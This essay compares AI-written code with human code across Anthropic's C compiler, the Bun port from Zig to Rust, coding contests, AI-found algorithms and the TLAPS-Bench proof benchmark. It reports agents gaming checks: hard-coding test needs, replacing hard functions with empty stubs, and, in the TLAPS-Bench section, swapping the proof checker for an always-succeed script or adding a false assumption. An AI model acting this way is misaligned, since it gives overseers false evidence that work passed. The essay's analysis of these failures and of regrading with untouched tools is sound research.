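Anthropic's C compiler, which company researcher Nicholas Carlini described in February 2026, shows how a better check can help coding agents. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel over nearly 2,000 sessions and wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. When all the agents got stuck on the same error in the kernel, Carlini had GCC, a long-established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled. Because GCC could correctly compile any file he chose, the agents always had more to check.

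There was no such check on speed, and the compiler's output ran more slowly than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini also wrote that new features often broke old ones towards the end, and that the Rust code was reasonable but far from an expert's. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the compiler that month. He compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong team of undergraduates might write, and saw nothing new in it. He also noticed places where the agents had written code just to pass the tests, for example by hard-coding what the tests needed from the system's header files instead of reading those files. Lockwood (2026) mentions in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that by late July nobody had changed the compiler's code for months. It was a demonstration that nobody had to maintain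 for users.

Lattner's verdict fits the popular claim well. Most programmers could not write a compiler that builds Linux, but a specialist would have written a better one.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for testing and packaging them. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig in a year, before language models could help much. In Zig, as in C, the programmer decides when to release memory, and Bun had memory leaks and use-after-free errors like the one in Redis's vector sets. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner says he gave himself a week to see whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, could port Bun to Rust, translating the code while keeping its behaviour. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was using his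 employer's product.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. The work went in stages:

1. **Rules.** Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded it in a table.
2. **Translation.** After a trial with three files, about 64 agents translated the rest, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. Two other agents reviewed each file. None of the code worked yet.
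3. **Compiling.** The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors after the agents had untangled the dependencies between parts of the program. Agents worked through them as a list.
4. **Testing.** Agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired whatever failed. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, 11 days after starting, when every test passed on every platform. The suite has about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million checks. He had written the suite in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. The model usage cost about $165,000 at public prices. His untested estimate is that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

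He had to correct the agents' procedure several times. When told to make every part compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He mostly changed the instructions and had the agents redo the code rather than repairing it himself.

The reviewing agents found real errors. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection, which the library does a moment later. By then Rust has automatically released the memory at the end of the block, so the library would have used released memory and then released it again. The code compiled, but the reviewing agent found the problem. It saw only the changed lines and had been told to assume they were wrong. Sumner had moved to Rust to avoid this kind of error, but Rust can't check memory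 that it hands to a library written in C, and Bun depends on several such libraries.

### What the tests missed

By the time Sumner published his account in July, users had found 19 regressions (faults the old version did not have) in about 780,000 lines of Rust. That is about one per 41,000 lines, though there was no stable release yet. Sumner says his team has fixed all 19.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a check that stops a program if some condition is false. Zig evaluates the condition in every build, but the agents translated the assertion into a Rust form that the compiler deletes from released builds to save time. Evaluating this condition also added a file to a list that Bun uses when a web page reloads during development. Without that step, reloading broke for some projects in released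 builds, though it still worked in debugging builds.

Another error came from a placeholder. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the right value. Nobody supplied it, so Bun could store only about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit. A careful programmer would have searched for such placeholders before merging, but people also leave them behind.

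Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, argues that the tests cannot justify the port (Kelley, 2026, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*). He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite caught everything. He calls the port a million lines of unreviewed code. He also thinks Bun's code was poor long before AI, and that its team could have removed many of the bugs by spending time on them, as TigerBeetle's developers did in Zig.

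Kelley is right that the suite missed many bugs, but a port only has to be no worse than the program it replaces. The suite had already missed the old bugs, and a faithful translation would keep many of them. The port should be judged by how often the suite missed a new difference between the versions, and 19 known cases is fairly good for a program of this size. Sumner's team also says that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, although some of those fixes came from extra work after the port.

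Kelley's objection is stronger against the claim that Rust made Bun better. Bun became 2–5% faster mainly because the compiler could optimise Rust and C++ code together, and Kelley says that Zig had supported this all along. He also credits the smaller program files to clean-up that the team could have done in Zig. Kelley created Zig, and Sumner works for the company whose model did the port, so both have an interest in the outcome.

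The 11 days also leave out much of the effort. Lockwood counted 2,475 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 27 July, up from 1,277 on 9 July, and suspected that the total cost was far above $165,000. His estimate of nearly $800,000 assumes spending of $10,000 a day, for which he has no direct evidence. Sumner had announced the release for 7 July and postponed it repeatedly, as Piirainen recounts in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. It came out on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. The release also contained much new work, so the delay does not measure how long the port took to repair.

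Anthropic's Claude Code had already been running on the port since 17 June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the unreleased version number in his own copy. Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed the change. According to *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026), the company Trigger.dev removed Node.js, the established alternative to Bun, from one of its products in October and ran everything there on Bun.

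Defects since the release are difficult to attribute. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, lists 166 issues fixed by 10 October, without saying which came from the port. A serious security flaw that month is not good evidence against the port, because it was in a shared component for unpacking compressed data. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun* (2026) reports the same flaw in Node.js, Python packages and other software. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) describes four things that broke when a Japanese programmer moved two projects to the new version. Small edits to the projects fixed all four, and at least some of the problems probably came from deliberate changes, such as stricter reading of a settings file.

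### Size or the check

If size set the limit, the largest programs should have gone worst. They did not.

| Program | Lines | What its makers could check it against | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite-like engine by three models | 19,000 | Tests by the same models | A wrong answer to a basic query |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 | GCC and public test suites | Slow compiled programs |
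| SQLite rewrite | 576,000 | Its own tests | Key lookups about 20,000 times slower |
| Bun in Rust | 780,000 | Tests written for the Zig version | 19 regressions by July, since fixed |

Five cases, counting ParticleDB, are too few to prove anything, and they used different models. The Bun port had the newest model and an expert directing it full time. Its agents also inherited a design, since Sumner had decided years before how to divide the program into parts, which is work that Sanfilippo thinks models do less well. Bun's success could therefore have come from the tests, the design, the model or the supervisor.

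The compiler helps separate the effect of tests from that of inherited code, because its agents had no source code to translate but could compare their results with GCC's. It compiled programs correctly, but the programs ran slowly, and the agents had a check only for correctness. The SQLite rewrite also gave right answers but was extremely slow. In both projects, quality was good only where an outside test measured it. ParticleDB fits this pattern too, because after Jepsen supplied an outside test, Orkes resolved 86 of the 96 issues in the versions Kingsbury examined.

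After a port passes the original program's tests, developers can also compare the two programs' output on new inputs. Bun's October release added a tool that finds type errors in TypeScript, ported from Microsoft's. It passed all 51,210 of Microsoft's checks, but Sumner's team did not consider that sufficient. They deliberately misconfigured 72 public projects and compared the two tools' error messages, down to the line and column. In one project, all 559 errors matched. The makers of the SQLite rewrite could have compared their program with the original in the same way. Orkes could to some extent have compared ParticleDB with Postgres, since ParticleDB accepts connections from programs written for Postgres.

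Ion Stoica said in his October keynote, according to Metadata, that AI cannot build new production systems. One reason may be that a new program has no original to copy. He described a gap between what people want and what they ask for, and another between test environments and the world. A test environment models only part of the world, so software can pass there and fail in use. He also described a Berkeley seminar in which students used agents to improve published research results. The goal was fixed and the starting point known, and ten of the twelve students beat the published result. The Bun port similarly had an existing program to work from, while ParticleDB was new.

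Even so, general checks exist for some new programs. Jepsen's testing library is free, and kellabyte, in *Building A Distributed SQL Database in 30 Days with AI*, describes using a similar tool, Porcupine, on a database written with AI in a language the programmer had never used. Porcupine examines a record of operations and reports whether they could have happened in some valid order. An agent can run such a tool as easily as a person can, but somebody first has to know that lost updates exist, decide which guarantee the database should offer, and state it precisely enough to test. ParticleDB's documentation did not state a guarantee that precisely, and most programmers who ask an agent for a database would not know to do so either.

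## Programming contests and algorithm design

Unlike ParticleDB's makers, the organisers of a programming contest specify everything a program must do, and a computer runs each entry on hidden tests during the contest. The finalists have practised this skill for years, so if the popular claim is right, they should still beat the models. Some of them did in 2025, but none did in the main contests of 2026.

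In a typical problem, a contestant might get a list of 10,000 numbers and have to determine whether any three of them add up to zero. Checking all of the roughly 167 billion sets of three would take longer than the time limit of a few seconds. A faster method sorts the list first. Then, for each number in turn, it puts one marker on the smallest number in the list and another on the largest, and adds up the three. If the total is below zero, the lower marker moves up one place, and if it is above zero, the upper marker moves down one place. The markers meet within 10,000 moves, so the whole search takes at most about 100 million moves. Much of a contestant's skill is in finding such methods, because a correct program that is too slow fails the larger tests.

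### From the middle of the field to the top

AlphaCode, which DeepMind introduced in February 2022, did about as well as the average entrant in the contests DeepMind used to test it. It generated a very large number of programs for each problem, filtered them, and grouped the rest by how they behaved (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). People still quote the comparison with average entrants, but it is out of date.

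| Contest | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI, just short of a bronze medal | About half did better |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI, second | One finalist did better |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI, sixth | 5 of 330 did better |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI, 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | OpenAI, first | Nobody did better |
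| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI, 8,300 points | Best score 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA, 535.4 points of 600 | Best score 498.27 |

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary school students. Each contestant works alone on six problems over two five-hour sessions and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Every problem has subtasks, so a program that handles only small inputs still earns some points. In 2025 OpenAI's system had the same time limit and submission cap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025).

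The ICPC is a contest in which teams of three university students share one computer, and a problem counts only if the program passes every test. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that its system's first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 finals, and that the hardest took nine submissions. The system could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini solved 10 problems, as Willison noted at the time. One of them was Problem C, which no university team solved, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini solved it in less than half an hour. The best team solved the other 11 problems, so C must be the one that took OpenAI's system nine submissions. At least one student team solved each of the two problems that Gemini missed. The next finals are scheduled for April 2027, so these results are still the latest.

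The annual finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, are the hardest test of the three because they bring together some of the best contestants in the world. In the heuristic division, programs compete for the best score on one problem with no known perfect answer. In 2025 OpenAI's model worked alone for ten hours and led for most of that time, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. An agent from Sakana AI later won one of AtCoder's ordinary heuristic contests against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing.

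In 2026 the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but OpenAI won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking used none of the inputs from the provisional one, so OpenAI could not have won by tuning its program to the visible scores.

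The algorithm division, which asks for exact answers, had been too hard for OpenAI's models a year earlier. In 2026 its system solved all five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists two problems at 900 points, one at 1,500 and two at 2,500. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), no person solved problem C or problem E, so the runner-up's 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D. OpenAI's system was stuck on D for about three hours but had little trouble with C, to which the organisers had assigned far fewer points. Even at this level, different problems are evidently hard for people and for models.

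OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system competed publicly against the finalists. Borys Minaiev, who works on the company's reasoning models, said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6 and could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

### How 1,800 attempts become 50 submissions

The IOI 2026 result has the fullest account of how a system won. The contest had 375 human participants (Zhong 2026, *IOI 2026*). Ficek and colleagues ran NVIDIA's system during the contest, before the problems were public. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

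For each problem, the model wrote 200 programs in the first round. The system discarded those that did not compile, sorted the rest into up to ten groups of similar programs, and submitted one from each group. The judge returned a score for each subtask. In the next round, the model saw these scores and three earlier programs, which the system chose because they succeeded on different parts of the problem. Five rounds used up the 50 submissions. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, bringing the total to 1,800 per problem, and the system chose ten to submit by running them on test inputs that the model had also written.

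The model needed repeated rounds to reach a gold medal score. On the 2025 problems, where gold took 438.3 points, the general version of the model scored about 304 with a single answer per problem and 502 after five rounds. The method gained much less on the ICPC's problems, where the judge reports only pass or fail. The average there rose from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved out of 12.

The system's lead over the best student is also smaller than it looks. Ficek and colleagues repeated the contest five times with their standard procedure, which never writes more than 200 programs a round, and scored between 495.0 and 545.8. The lowest score is just under the top student's 498.27. The live run used up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors at once, and they describe it as a comparison under equal time and submission rules, not equal resources. Costs have since fallen, at least for older problems. Vals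 AI's *IOI* (2026) lists two models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, with perfect scores on its set of olympiad problems in November, at $5.31 and $6.50 per test. A model may have seen solutions to these problems in training, which could not have happened in the live run.

A contest winner is not necessarily a good software engineer, because contestants write short programs that nobody has to maintain, for requirements that never change. But finding a fast method for a hard problem is expert work, which models are bad at according to the popular claim.

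### New algorithms in autumn 2026

Contest organisers already know a solution to every problem they set, but in research nobody does. One example is the three-number problem from the start of this section, which computer scientists call 3SUM. The two-marker method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers. For decades researchers found only slight improvements, and many came to assume that no method could be much faster. They made the same assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of places on a map of *n* places, which takes about *n*³ steps. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

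*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypotheses. It lowered the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm.

Claude's algorithm calculates one in every √*D* entries of the product of two tables, one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns. The full product has *N*² entries, and each takes *D* multiplications, so calculating only the needed entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps. The best previous method was to calculate the whole product in slightly more than *N*² steps. Claude's algorithm starts from a 1982 method of that kind, by Don Coppersmith, and leaves out the steps that contribute only to unneeded entries. The version in the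 paper takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, fewer than the *N*² needed to write down the whole product.

The two specialists had tried the same idea with other formulas, including ones from 1990, and failed. After Claude found an algorithm that worked, they studied it, simplified and strengthened it, and worked out what else followed from it. Claude checked the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Other people had already done a large part of the work over the years by showing how to convert 3SUM and the shortest-route problem into this question about tables, to try to prove that the question was hard. Because of those conversions, the new algorithm led to faster methods for dozens of problems.

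Claude's algorithm is hard to classify under Terence Tao's distinction between applying standard techniques and finding new ones. Its ingredients were more than forty years old, and a broad knowledge of old formulas may have helped Claude pick the right one. But two leading experts on the problem had the same general idea and could not make it work, so broad knowledge is at most part of the reason Claude succeeded.

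The spanning-tree result followed in November. If each possible cable between towns has a price, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. Khanna, Putterman and Song published a deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) that finds such a tree in time that grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted on Scott Aaronson's blog, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

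The same division of labour appears in work on a related problem, choosing a tree that avoids overloading any one link. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a publicly available model, discovered an initial, more complicated algorithm, which the human researchers then simplified. In *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), models only helped with some of the proofs.

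These results are theoretical and are unlikely to make software faster soon. For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*², and the new method's overheads would outweigh that saving. Even with no overheads, the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new method halved the work. The bound for tables applies only when *N* is at least *D*^18, so with ten columns the first table would need 10^18 rows.

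The practical gain from the spanning-tree algorithm is also tiny. Since 2000, the best deterministic method had taken *m* steps multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Cristian points out in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that this factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. A randomised method from 1995 already took linear time on average. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that is as fast as any deterministic method that works by comparing edge weights, though nobody knew how fast that was. If the new algorithm also only compares edge weights, theirs must run in linear time too.

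Successes like these do not show how often models succeed, because researchers publish the open problems that a model solved and seldom mention those on which it made no progress.

### Proofs about real systems

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this selection in *TLAPS-Bench* by fixing the list of problems in advance. The benchmark uses TLA+, a language for describing how systems with many interacting parts may behave. Each task gives an agent such a description and a property, and the agent has to prove that the property always holds or find a case in which it fails. A program called TLAPS checks every step of the proof.

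One of the systems is etcd, which keeps copies of data on several servers. The servers elect a leader by voting in numbered rounds, and two leaders in the same round could accept contradictory changes. To prove that no round has two leaders, an agent needs two facts that this property does not mention: every leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in one round. With five servers, any two majorities of three share at least one server. That server voted only once in that round, so the two leaders must be the same. The agent also has to show that no action the system takes can make either fact false. This is usually the hard part because a real system has many kinds of action.

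Cheng and colleagues tested only OpenAI models and counted a property as proved if any of three runs succeeded. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70 properties (44.3%), and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Twenty of Sol's 31 proofs came from two of the twelve systems. It proved 11 of the other 50 properties, and none of the 18 about ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. Astra proved two of the ZooKeeper properties. It found a compact way to treat recorded votes and messages still in transit as the same thing, while a weaker model wrote about 13,000 lines on the same two properties and ran out of its allowance.

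Across all the models, about 70% of the failed attempts were incomplete proofs, in which the agent had not found strong enough supporting facts or had proved some without connecting them to the goal. In another quarter of the failures, the agent gave the entire problem to an automatic solver without breaking it into manageable pieces.

No people attempted the benchmark's tasks, so it does not show that specialists outperform models. In Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a co-author writes that in practice almost everybody tests such descriptions on small cases and almost nobody proves them, and that he had always avoided TLAPS himself. He says the team chose the 70 properties by removing those that current agents can already prove, including a classic protocol for reaching agreement when some servers send false information. Cheng and colleagues also used agents to prove properties of several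 database components that nobody had proved before. An average programmer would probably score close to zero on the 70, and a specialist with enough months might prove most of them.

### Checkability against depth

The contest wins and the new algorithms share three features unrelated to how narrow the field is. Each problem was stated so precisely that a solver had no need to ask questions. A computer could easily check each answer, once any proof was written in Lean. The system could also fail many times without losing anything. Karpathy's account of training predicts success in such cases, so checkability might mark the boundary better than depth does. The table compares checkability and depth on cases where there are human results for comparison.

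| Case | Expert work? | Could the model check its attempts? | Result | Which idea fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder finals, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Beat the finalists | Checkability |
| 3SUM | Yes | Yes, by formal proof | Solved what specialists had not | Checkability |
| Small speedups in Python libraries | Yes | Yes | Level with the expert on a typical task | Checkability |
| Larger speedups, often in C | Yes | Yes | Matched the expert on at most 44% of tasks | Depth |
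| Replayed statistics contest | Yes | No, the data were hidden | Worse than the statisticians | Both |
| Design of a board game program | No | No | Fewer concepts had their own class than in students' programs | Checkability |
| Epoch AI's basic charts | No | No | Usually acceptable | Breadth |

Checkability explains the results better than depth does, though seven cases picked with hindsight are a weak test. It has some additional support because Karpathy published his account in November 2025, before the AtCoder wins of 2026 and the 3SUM result. The larger speedups support depth if the question is who is ahead, but models have improved on them quickly, as the checkability explanation would lead us to expect.

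The charts are a counterexample, because the model does well even though a person judges them by eye. Such routine work is so common in the training data that a model may not need a check. TLAPS-Bench is a counterexample that is harder to explain, because the best model failed on more than half of the properties despite having exact statements, a perfect checker and as many tries as the agent's budget allowed.

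One possible reason is that a reliable check does not always give useful information. An IOI judge reports which subtasks a program passed, so the next attempt can build on a partial success. NVIDIA's system gained far more from this feedback than from the ICPC's pass-or-fail results. A proof checker reports which steps failed, but it does not supply a supporting fact that the agent lacks.

Practice material may also explain the difference. Ficek and colleagues trained their models on 22,000 past contest problems, whereas few people have ever written TLAPS proofs. In their experiments on a small model, imitating a stronger model's worked solutions raised the score on the 2025 olympiad from 130 to 280 points. Automatically scored practice, the mechanism in Karpathy's account, then added only 11 points, and repeated attempts with feedback from the judge brought the score to 468. The stronger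 model had probably learned from scored practice itself, so these results do not refute Karpathy, but they suggest that good examples and a check at the time of the task can matter as much as practice.

The agent must also be unable to tamper with the check. In one run on TLAPS-Bench, an agent replaced the proof checker with a short script that always reported success, and in another it added a false assumption from which anything can be proved. Cheng and colleagues therefore regrade every proof with untouched tools and a read-only copy of the problem.

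Even a perfect check covers only what somebody wrote down. While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 faults in the descriptions and properties themselves. One was in the description of MongoDB, a widely used database. It allowed a single transaction to read data as of two different moments if it went through two routers, which pass requests on to the servers. An agent found the fault, which the existing tests could not reveal because they had used only one router.

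## How the choice of measure changes the verdict, and a study that would settle it

The cases so far use more than a dozen measures of code quality, from warnings per function to contest points, and compare models of different ages with very different people. The last column of the table shows which part of the original claim each case bears on, with "script" for script-level code and "narrow" for a narrow, demanding domain.

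| Task | People compared | Models from | Measure | Verdict on the models | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis and other systems code | Programmers Sanfilippo has read | 2024–2026 | One expert's opinion, not blinded | Above decent code, below the best | Narrow, specialist |
| Functions in Python, Java and C | Authors of public GitHub code | 2023–2026 | Static analysis | Shorter, and often less secure | Script, average |
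| Contest and practice problems | Users of the sites | 2024 | Estimated repair time | Tidier, but often wrong | Script, average |
| A board game in Java | Postgraduate students | 2025–2026 | Concepts with their own class | Worse | Script, average |
| A feature for a Java web application | Mostly professional developers | 2024 | Time for someone else to extend it | No clear difference, with AI as an assistant | Script, average |
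| Basic charts | Epoch AI's staff | Autumn 2026 | Staff judgement | Usually acceptable | Script, specialist |
| Statistics contest | PhD-level statisticians | 2025–2026 | Size of errors | Worse, with some enormous errors | Narrow, specialist |
| Small repairs to open-source projects | The projects' developers | 2024–2025 | Blinded review by maintainers | About half of the working patches rejected | Narrow, specialist |
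| Later tasks built on earlier code | The projects' developers | 2025–2026 | Success of the later task | Worse for three of four models | Narrow, specialist |
| Small speedups in Python libraries | The experts who made them | Up to early 2026 | Speedup ratio | Level on a typical task, with some very bad results | Narrow, specialist |
| Larger speedups, often in C | The experts who made them | 2026 | Reaching 95% of the expert's speedup | 44% of tasks at best | Narrow, specialist |
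| A C compiler | The makers of GCC | Early 2026 | Tests, speed and an expert's review | Correct but slow | Narrow, specialist |
| Moving Bun to Rust | The authors of the Zig version | Spring 2026 | Existing tests, then users' reports | 19 known new faults, since fixed | Narrow, specialist |
| AtCoder finals | The finalists | 2026 | Contest points | Better | Narrow, specialist |
| 3SUM | Leading theorists | Autumn 2026 | Computer-checked proof | Solved what they had not | Narrow, specialist |
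| Merged code in public projects | Contributors to public projects | 2024–2026 | How long code lasts, and repairs | Depends on the method | Mixed |

Ten of the sixteen rows compare models with specialists in a demanding domain, and the verdicts on the models range from much worse to better. Only four rows address the other half of the claim, that models write routine code better than the average programmer, and none of them compares a current model working alone with typical professionals. This half has the weaker evidence, although programmers tend to treat it as obvious.

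Only the charts compare a model with specialists on routine work, and they show that the model's work was acceptable, not that it was better. No row compares models with average programmers in a narrow domain, but some of the others give indirect evidence. If a model matches specialists, and specialists outperform average programmers in their own field, then the model must outperform average programmers there too. This reasoning applies to contests and small speedups. Where a model does worse than the specialists, we can't infer how it compares with the average programmer.

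### The same code, different verdicts

Some of the disagreement between rows comes from the measures, which can give different verdicts on the same code. Improta and colleagues compared 280,518 C functions written by people with versions of the same functions written by the model gpt-oss-20B. The table compares the security warnings for the two sets in five ways. The rates per line are calculated from the average length of the functions.

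| Measure | Human code | gpt-oss-20B | Who looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a warning | 8.9% | 9.4% | People |
| Warnings in total | 58,061 | 48,222 | Model |
| Warnings per 1,000 lines | 7.8 | 11.8 | People |
| Severe warnings in total | 13,565 | 5,941 | Model |
| Severe warnings per 1,000 lines | 1.8 | 1.5 | Model |

All five are correct, and a writer could support either side by reporting only one. The severe warnings probably matter most to someone worried about attacks, but a reader would want to know that the researcher chose that measure before seeing the numbers.

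The same study contains a second reversal. ChatGPT's Python was harder to predict than human Python, at 5.26 bits per token against 5.06, but human Python was the hardest to predict once the researchers replaced the names with placeholders. ChatGPT had used varied names for a narrow set of structures.

The evidence is also mixed on whether AI or human programmers duplicate more code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 27.57% of the lines in human-written files were duplicates, a substantially higher share than in AI-generated files. Nearly all the human duplication was between files. Yet the AI-generated files had slightly more copied passages per file. In SlopCodeBench, agents' programs also scored higher than human projects on verbosity, which counts duplicated lines.

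Results from field data depend even more on the method. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's code seemed to last slightly longer than people's when they weighted every line equally. When they weighted every block of consecutive lines equally, the hazard ratio rose to 1.56, where a ratio above 1 means that Devin's code lasted less time. The ratio was 0.62 when they used only the 31 projects that contained both Devin's code and people's, and 1.70 when they required at least eight months of follow-up. The follow-up requirement removed 62% of Devin's lines, including its one very large pull request.

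Whether models are as good as specialists also depends on which specialists they are compared with. According to ScienceBlog, models and human teams wrote code for four biomedical data tasks, and on three of them the models matched the median team but fell well short of the best. The human teams also had extra data and could submit several attempts, while each model had only one.

### Choosing a measure

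A study should first establish what the code is for. Suppose that program A takes one hour to write and two hours each time someone changes it, while program B takes four hours to write and an hour and a half per change. After *n* changes, A has taken 1 + 2*n* hours and B has taken 4 + 1.5*n*, so the totals are equal at six changes. For a script that nobody will change, A is better by three hours. For a library that people change 50 times in ten years, A takes 101 hours and B takes 79. A study of the script should therefore measure whether the answer was right and how long the user waited for it. A study of the library should measure how long later changes took and how often the library failed.

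Outcomes are better measures than proxies. An outcome is something a user or maintainer cares about directly, such as a crash or an hour of work, and a proxy is a number that is supposed to predict it. Cyclomatic complexity is a popular proxy, but in experiments by Patel and colleagues it did not predict which later tasks would fail. A proxy is reasonable when someone has shown that it predicts the outcome for similar code, or when the outcome would take years to observe.

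Researchers should also choose the main measure before they see any results. If a model and a person are equally good, and a researcher tries five independent measures with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Rahman and colleagues cite a test of 3,072 defensible ways to analyse the data of one published study, in which fewer than 0.2% reproduced its result. To address this problem, they ran 88 analyses and published them all. The two approaches work well together because the main measure gives the verdict and the other analyses show how easily it changes.

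A study should report the worst case as well as the average, and rare disasters take many runs to find. If a model produces a disastrous program 5% of the time, 20 runs have only a 64% chance of including one, and it takes 59 runs to raise that to 95%. An average error can also be misleadingly small because overestimates offset underestimates. One script that Perrett and colleagues tested had an RMSE of 1,160 standard deviations but an average error of only 4.8.

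A study that counts faults should also control for length. The safest method is to count them per program, but only in programs that pass the same thorough tests. If that is impossible, the study should report the count both per program and per 1,000 lines.

### A checklist of nine characteristics

People easily forget the kinds of quality they aren't measuring. ISO/IEC 25010, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. The table phrases each one as a question and gives the evidence from the cases.

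| Characteristic | Question | Evidence comparing models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Does it do everything its users need, correctly? | Plenty, from tests and contests |
| Performance efficiency | How much time, memory and energy does it use? | Good, from the speedup benchmarks |
| Compatibility | Does it work alongside other programs and exchange data with them? | Little, mainly from the Bun port |
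| Interaction capability | Can the intended users operate it? | Almost none |
| Reliability | Does it keep working when something goes wrong? | Jepsen's reports, but no matched pairs |
| Security | Does it resist attack? | Many counts of warnings, few real attacks |
| Maintainability | Can other people change it easily? | A few experiments with later tasks |
| Flexibility | Can people move it to other machines or heavier loads? | Almost none |
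| Safety | Could it put people or property in danger? | None |

The checklist is for choosing measures, and adding the nine scores into one total would hide the choice of weights. A program that renames photographs needs the first row and, because it handles private files, perhaps security. A payment database needs at least six rows. ISO added safety in the 2023 edition, and a separate standard covers what happens when people use a product. ISO (2026) has published a draft revision of ISO/IEC 25023, a companion standard that gives measures for the characteristics.

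Research has covered the qualities of AI-generated code unevenly. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, sorted 109 papers by the qualities they examined. Security made up 33.6% of the total, performance efficiency 23.3%, maintainability 17.2% and reliability only 5.2%. The same researchers held two workshops with people from industry, who put maintainability and readability first. Researchers may prefer to study security and speed because tools can measure them quickly, whereas maintenance takes years to observe.

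### A study that could decide the claim

A deciding study would fill all four cells at once, with the same rules for everyone. It needs three kinds of author: a current agent working alone, typical professionals, and specialists. All three would do both routine tasks and specialist tasks, in these steps:

1. **Recruiting.** The organisers draw typical professionals at random from the staff of ordinary employers, not from volunteers or authors of popular public code. They find specialists by asking people in databases, compilers and performance engineering whose work they respect.
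2. **Writing the tasks.** Other specialists write new tasks and keep them unpublished. Each task says what the code is for and how long people will use it. A computer can score the results of half the tasks in each group, and the other half need human judgement.
3. **Doing the work.** Everyone gets the same documentation, test tools and profilers, and the same time limit. The people work without language models. Each author submits one program per task, and the agent's attempts all count, including any that crash.
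4. **Testing.** The organisers run hidden tests, time the programs and try to break into them.
5. **Blind grading.** A program that standardises layout formats all the code. Specialists who did not take part then see two programs for the same task and choose the one they would rather be responsible for.
6. **A later change.** A new programmer or agent receives one version at random and has to extend it. The organisers write this request before they see any of the programs.

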